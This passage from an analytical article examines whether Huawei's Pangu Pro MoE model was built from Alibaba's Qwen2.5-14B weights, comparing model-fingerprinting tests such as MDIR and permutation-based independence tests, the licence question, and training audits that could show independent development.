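CKA also missed a real relationship, giving SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-7B a score of just 0.323. SOLAR-10.7B is an upscaled model whose developers extended Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48 and then trained it further. No single threshold can accept this pair and reject the two unrelated pairs above. The absence of upscaled models from LeaFBench is therefore a concern, because a method that recognises fine-tuned models can still fail on upscaled ones.

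Liu and colleagues propose the functional network fingerprint (FNF) as an alternative. It finds groups of neurons that become active together, tracks each group's average activity as the model processes a text, and correlates these patterns between models. FNF scored SOLAR and Mistral-7B at 0.574, and no unrelated pair above about 0.38. The gap is encouraging, but few pairs were tested. Each score is also the highest of 4,096 correlations, from comparing 64 groups in one model with 64 in the other, which makes unrelated models more likely to match by chance.

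FNF's definition of related models is also broader than shared lineage. Liu and colleagues count Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B as a successful match because they belong to one family, but models of different sizes in a family needn't inherit weights from each other. LeaFBench puts Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B in separate lineages for this reason. A high FNF score between Pangu and Qwen would therefore not show whether Huawei had copied any weights.

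These failures don't directly apply to the standard-deviation fingerprint, which is computed from a model's weights without running the model. Shao and colleagues suggest that giving two models the same inputs makes their activations and gradients more similar, while their weights remain distinct. If so, the problem affects HonestAGI's later comparison of activations more than its original fingerprint.

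### Methods that use more of the weights

HonestAGI's method reduces each matrix to one number, so an obvious way to lower the risk of coincidental matches is to keep more information. Several newer methods do this with singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The standard deviation is closely related to them. For a matrix with *N* entries that average about zero,

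*s*² ≈ (σ₁² + σ₂² + … ) / *N*

where *s* is the standard deviation and the σ's are the singular values. HonestAGI's fingerprint therefore keeps only the total of the squared singular values. Two matrices with the same total can have very different singular values, for example a few large ones in one matrix and many moderate ones in the other.

GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), compares the singular values of products of attention matrices, not of each matrix separately. Unlike HonestAGI's standard deviations, these products stay the same when someone rescales V and O so that the changes cancel out. GhostSpec then measures the distance between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and matches the layers with an alignment algorithm. This avoids HonestAGI's assumption that, when models differ in depth, stretching the shorter curve lines up the right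 layers.

AWM compares whole weight matrices. Related models may store their neurons in different orders, so AWM must first match the neurons. Its test set has 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. Even no false positives among 90 independent unrelated pairs would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.3%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, used a method closer to HonestAGI's. They also reduced each matrix to one number and correlated the resulting curves across layers, but their number measures how quickly the matrix's largest squared singular values fall off and does not depend on the matrix's overall scale. They assembled up to 499 models and found that feed-forward layers separate independently trained models better than attention layers do.

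If the same is true of standard deviations, HonestAGI built its main fingerprint on the less informative part of the network, and the similar feed-forward curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B deserve more weight than the paper gave them. LeaFBench can't confirm this, because the version of the fingerprint Shao and colleagues describe uses only the attention matrices.

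## Other tests of the two models, and how independent training could be shown

Pangu Pro MoE could contain Qwen's weights even if HonestAGI's fingerprint were worthless, and a test that compares the weights more closely might detect them. Ruichong Zhang published such a test, MDIR (Matrix-Driven Instant Review), in August 2025, a month after the dispute began. It found a far stronger match between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B than HonestAGI had, and most objections to HonestAGI's fingerprint don't apply to MDIR.

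### How MDIR works

MDIR starts from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. In both Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, an embedding has 5,120 numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel.

Two models that learn from similar text usually end up with similar relations among their embeddings. In both, "Paris" will probably be closer to "London" than to "bicycle". This isn't evidence of copying, and a test that relies on it will produce false positives. But the channels have no fixed meaning. Which channel ends up carrying which information depends largely on the random starting weights, so an independently trained model's embeddings should look like a rotated version of the other model's. MDIR therefore tests whether the individual channels line up:

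1. Take the tokens that appear in both vocabularies and put their embeddings into two matrices, *E* and *E*′, with one row per token in the same order.
2. Find the rotation *Ũ* that best aligns the two sets of embeddings. If the singular value decomposition of *E*′ᵀ*E* is *USV*ᵀ, this rotation is *Ũ* = *UV*ᵀ. (Strictly, it may include a reflection.)
3. Find the one-to-one matching of channels that agrees best with the rotation. The score, called the trace and written *c* here, is the sum of the entries of *Ũ* that link matched channels.
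4. Calculate how likely a trace this large would be if the models were unrelated.

If one model inherited its channels from the other, the best rotation changes very little. Each channel maps mostly onto its counterpart, so the matched entries are close to 1 and the trace approaches its maximum of 5,120. Between unrelated models, each channel maps onto a mixture of all the other model's channels, and a typical entry is about 1/√5120, or 0.014. Step 3 also handles cases where a copier shuffled the channels to hide the match.

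For the last step, MDIR assumes that every rotation is equally likely when the models are unrelated. For any single matching of *n* channels, the trace then behaves almost like a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chance that it exceeds a large value *c* is roughly exp(−*c*²/2) or less. Because MDIR picks the best of all *n*! possible matchings, it multiplies this chance by *n*!:

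*p* ≤ *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2)

### The result for Pangu and Qwen

Ruichong Zhang found that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B share 101,486 tokens, about two thirds of each vocabulary. The embeddings of these tokens gave a trace of 3862 and a p-value of 10^−3,222,373.

Readers can check the p-value from the trace. With *n* = 5120, the natural logarithm of *n*! is about 38,615, and 3862²/2 is 7,457,522. Subtracting the second from the first gives a bound on ln *p* of about −7,418,907, and dividing by ln 10 gives *p* ≤ 10^−3,221,990. The published exponent is larger by 383, but rounding explains the gap, since a trace of 3862.23 would give the published exponent almost exactly.

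The trace is easier to interpret than a p-value with three million zeros. It is 75% of the maximum, so on average a channel in one model has a weight of 0.75 on its counterpart in the other. By the formula above, a trace below about 278, or 5% of the maximum, would not have been significant.

MDIR reports a p-value of 10^−361,049 for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, an acknowledged upcycled model, and its dense parent. Both have a hidden size of 2,048, and working backwards from the p-value gives a trace of about 1,300, or 63% of the maximum. By this measure Pangu, at 75%, resembles Qwen2.5-14B more closely than Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B resembles its parent.

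### Whether unrelated models can match

The p-value depends on the assumption that all rotations are equally likely between unrelated models. In a January 2026 revision of the MDIR paper, Zhang and Goldstein prove this when one model's embeddings are fresh random numbers. Trained embeddings aren't random, so the proof doesn't fully cover comparisons between two trained models, and the assumption needs support from experiments.

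In the most useful experiment, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models with 291 million parameters each. They used two random seeds, which determine the starting weights, and trained one model from each seed on general web text and another on mathematical text. Models with the same seed matched clearly even after training on different data, but models with different seeds showed no significant match even after training on the same data.

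Critics of HonestAGI's fingerprint feared nearly the opposite, that similar training might produce a match without any copying. The experiment also gives them some support, because HonestAGI built its main fingerprint on attention matrices. When Zhang and Goldstein compared these matrices across models with different seeds, they saw faint block-like patterns, and they suggest that training on the same data can produce similar attention features.

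MDIR found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large models from different companies with very similar architectures. This is a good control for the objection that Pangu and Qwen match because they share dimensions. MDIR also identified all the known relationships in a set of 25 models, including two upcycled MoEs, a type of model missing from LeaFBench. CKA had missed SOLAR-10.7B, an enlarged version of Mistral-7B, but MDIR recovered its exact construction, which is the first 24 layers of Mistral followed by the last 24.

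These controls can't confirm a probability as small as 10^−3,222,373, and nothing could, because the chance that someone loaded the wrong file or made a programming error is vastly larger. The exact exponent is also unreliable, because a change of 0.23 in the trace moves it by 383, and the bound comes from a result about the limit of very large matrices. But these problems hardly affect the conclusion, because a few unusual channels that independent models happened to share could not produce a score of 3,862. Each matched pair of channels can add at most 1 to the trace, so that score needs contributions from at least 3,862 pairs.

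Rounding errors in the weights are not a serious concern either. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the embeddings to two models, the models became almost useless, but the trace fell by less than 1%. The rotation can become numerically unstable if *E*′ᵀ*E* has many singular values close to zero, though it's hard to see how instability would align thousands of channels.

A bigger weakness is that the Pangu figure comes from a single author's calculation. Repeating it should take little compute, since it needs only the two public embedding matrices. Huawei's denial came a month before the MDIR paper, so it doesn't address it.

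In the revision, Zhang and Goldstein are more cautious about Pangu than the original result might suggest. They list Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin", separately from a group of independently developed models that includes Kimi K2. The label seems to describe what is publicly known about Pangu's history, not a negative test result. The revision's detailed plots of matched channels show pairs other than Pangu and Qwen. Zhang and Goldstein also write that they did not design the method to make direct accusations.

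### What a match would leave open

A new tokenizer would not have hidden reuse of Qwen's weights. Zhang and Goldstein replaced the tokenizer and embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, starting the new embeddings at zero, and continued training. There was no significant match with the original model after 1.6 billion tokens, but all 896 channels lined up after 4.8 billion. The new embeddings had to work with the inherited layers, so they took on the old arrangement of channels during training.

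The claim that Huawei changed the vocabulary to hide copying matters less after this experiment, because the change would not have hidden it. The experiment also means that a match in the embeddings doesn't show which weights were copied. Huawei could in principle have copied the embeddings, the inner layers or both. MDIR also has a step that compares the attention and feed-forward matrices layer by layer, and applying it to Pangu would help to distinguish these cases.

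The experiment with different seeds suggests that two models could also match because they started from the same random weights. This is very unlikely for separate companies, because both teams would have needed to use the same seed and random-number generator and fill matrices of the same shape in the same order. Huawei's expert layers and vocabulary have different shapes from Alibaba's, and Huawei used different hardware and software.

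MDIR also gives the same result when the two models are swapped, so it can't show which came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to work this out by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same parent. Measured from the parent, the two sets of weight changes usually point in unrelated directions, so the cosine between them is close to 0. Measured from one of the children, the changes leading to the parent and to the other child partly overlap, and the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, if both children moved equally far from the parent. The model with the lower value is therefore probably the parent. On 176 language models from 16 families, this rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions.

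However, this rule would not settle which model is the parent here. The obvious models to compare them with are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and these put Qwen in the middle whichever of the two came first, so the rule would always point to Qwen as the parent. Using a fine-tuned version of Pangu would bias the result towards Pangu for the same reason.

Alibaba published Qwen2.5-14B in September 2024, nine months before Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE. If the models share a lineage, the simplest explanation is that Huawei started from Alibaba's public weights. Both models could instead descend from an unpublished model, but there is no evidence of one.

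### A test with fewer assumptions

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate p-values without MDIR's assumption about rotations. The method relies on the internal units of a feed-forward network having no natural order. If the units had started in a different order, standard training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. So if two models are independent, no order of the first model's units should match the second model better than any other order, except by luck.

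The test shuffles the units of one model many times and measures how similar each shuffled copy is to the other model. If the original order scores higher than all 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1/100. The test works whatever data the models learned from and requires no assumptions about how the second developer trained its model. A faster version, which can produce much smaller p-values, matches each unit to its most similar counterpart and checks whether the matching follows the original order.

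Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, including the pair of Llama 2 and Llemma, a derivative trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset with the same method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The test showed no sign of a relationship at any of four checkpoints, up to 18 billion tokens. This experiment addresses the similar-recipe objection more directly than any comparison between existing models, although 18 billion tokens is a small fraction of a full training run.

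The exact test needs models with the same dimensions, and a copier can defeat it by shuffling the units after training. The team therefore built a second test that runs text through both models and matches their units twice, once using the gate matrix and once using the up matrix. In related models the two matchings agree. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 independent pairs looked like ordinary p-values, and it still detected a relationship after the team had replaced individual feed-forward networks with newly trained ones. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

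Pangu's experts are much narrower than Qwen's feed-forward networks, so the exact feed-forward test doesn't apply to this pair. The second test might apply, because an expert cut from Qwen's network should contain units that match some of Qwen's. Random resetting like that used in Alibaba's own upcycling would weaken the signal.

Shuffling would also be a simple check on MDIR. Embedding channels have no natural order either, so someone could shuffle Pangu's 5,120 channels 999 times and compare each version with Qwen's embeddings for the shared tokens. If the original order matched Qwen's more closely than every shuffled version did, the p-value would be 0.001. This is far less extreme than MDIR's figure, but it would rest on a weaker assumption. A negative result would be less informative, because it could mean either that the models are independent or that someone had reordered the channels.

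None of these tests detects every kind of borrowing. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their starting weights are independent, even if one learned from text that the other generated. Huawei could have trained Pangu on Qwen's outputs without leaving a match in the weights.

### Copyright notices, the whistleblower and the licence

The other evidence against Huawei is much weaker. TMTPost reported that Huawei's code contains a Qwen copyright notice. The same notice appears at the top of the public Qwen2 code in Transformers, a widely used software library. That code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who redistributes it to keep such notices. A developer trying to conceal copied weights would have had good reason to delete the notice.

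In July 2025, an anonymous GitHub user who claimed to belong to Huawei's Pangu team posted a long account of the team's work. The user alleged that a group inside the company had continued training Qwen models and presented the results as its own work. Nobody has publicly confirmed the user's identity or produced internal records that support the account. The account agrees with HonestAGI's analysis but adds little evidence, because it appeared later and the user could already have known the main accusation. It would be more useful if it led to files or records that others could check.

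Reusing Qwen's weights would not necessarily have been improper. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0 as well, which lets anyone modify the model and distribute the result, including commercially. The main conditions are to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark modified files. If Huawei did use the weights, a notice that covers only code might not meet these conditions.

If Pangu Pro MoE started from Qwen's weights, the more serious issue would be Huawei's public description of the model. The Decoder reported that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its Ascend hardware. That statement would be false even if Huawei met every licence condition, and it would have misled readers about what Ascend chips had achieved. Alibaba reports training the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, and a model built from one of them would benefit from that training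 before Huawei began its own on 13 trillion tokens.

### What Huawei could disclose

Tests on finished models can provide strong evidence of shared lineage, but failing to find a match never proves independence. A developer that wants to show it trained a model from scratch has to provide records of the training.

The most useful record would be the earliest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from the start of training. If Pangu was upcycled from Qwen, its attention matrices would have been almost identical to Qwen's at that point, before training on trillions of tokens made them less similar. An auditor could compare the two directly. If Huawei also disclosed its random seed and initialisation code, the auditor could regenerate the starting weights and check that they match the checkpoint.

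Training logs would also help show whether Pangu was trained independently. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token, and a model that assigns every token the same probability has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. For Pangu this is ln 153,376, or about 11.9. A model trained from scratch should start near that value, while one that inherits most of a working network should start lower or fall much faster. But logs are easy to fake, so they are convincing only with checkpoints that reproduce them.

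Jia and colleagues proposed a more formal procedure, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between them. An auditor then repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that each ends close to the next saved checkpoint. Inventing a false history therefore takes a lot of computation, because real training has to lead from each invented checkpoint to the next.

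The results won't match exactly, because chips can round and add numbers in slightly different ways. The auditor has to allow some tolerance, and researchers later found ways to exploit this tolerance with forged records. For Pangu, the auditor would probably need Ascend chips to keep the tolerance small.

Choi and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 with proof-of-training-data, which aims to verify what data a model was trained on. Models tend to memorize recent training data especially well, so if a developer claims that a checkpoint was just trained on a certain batch of text, one check is whether it predicts that text unusually well. The method can still miss small omissions or additions, and the developer has to show the auditor the data, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

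Neither procedure would settle the Pangu dispute if the auditor only checked intervals at random. If training began from Qwen's weights, an honest record of the 13 trillion tokens that followed would pass every check after the first checkpoint. If Huawei had saved 1,000 intervals and inserted one false step from random weights to upcycled ones, ten random checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. The auditor should therefore always repeat the first interval and any later one in which the weights change unusually fast.

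Huawei could give an independent auditor confidential access to a few early checkpoints, the matching data and the initialisation code, without publishing any of them. Records produced only after an accusation are less convincing, because the company has had time to fabricate them. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint during training. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the weights but lets an auditor confirm later that nobody has changed them.
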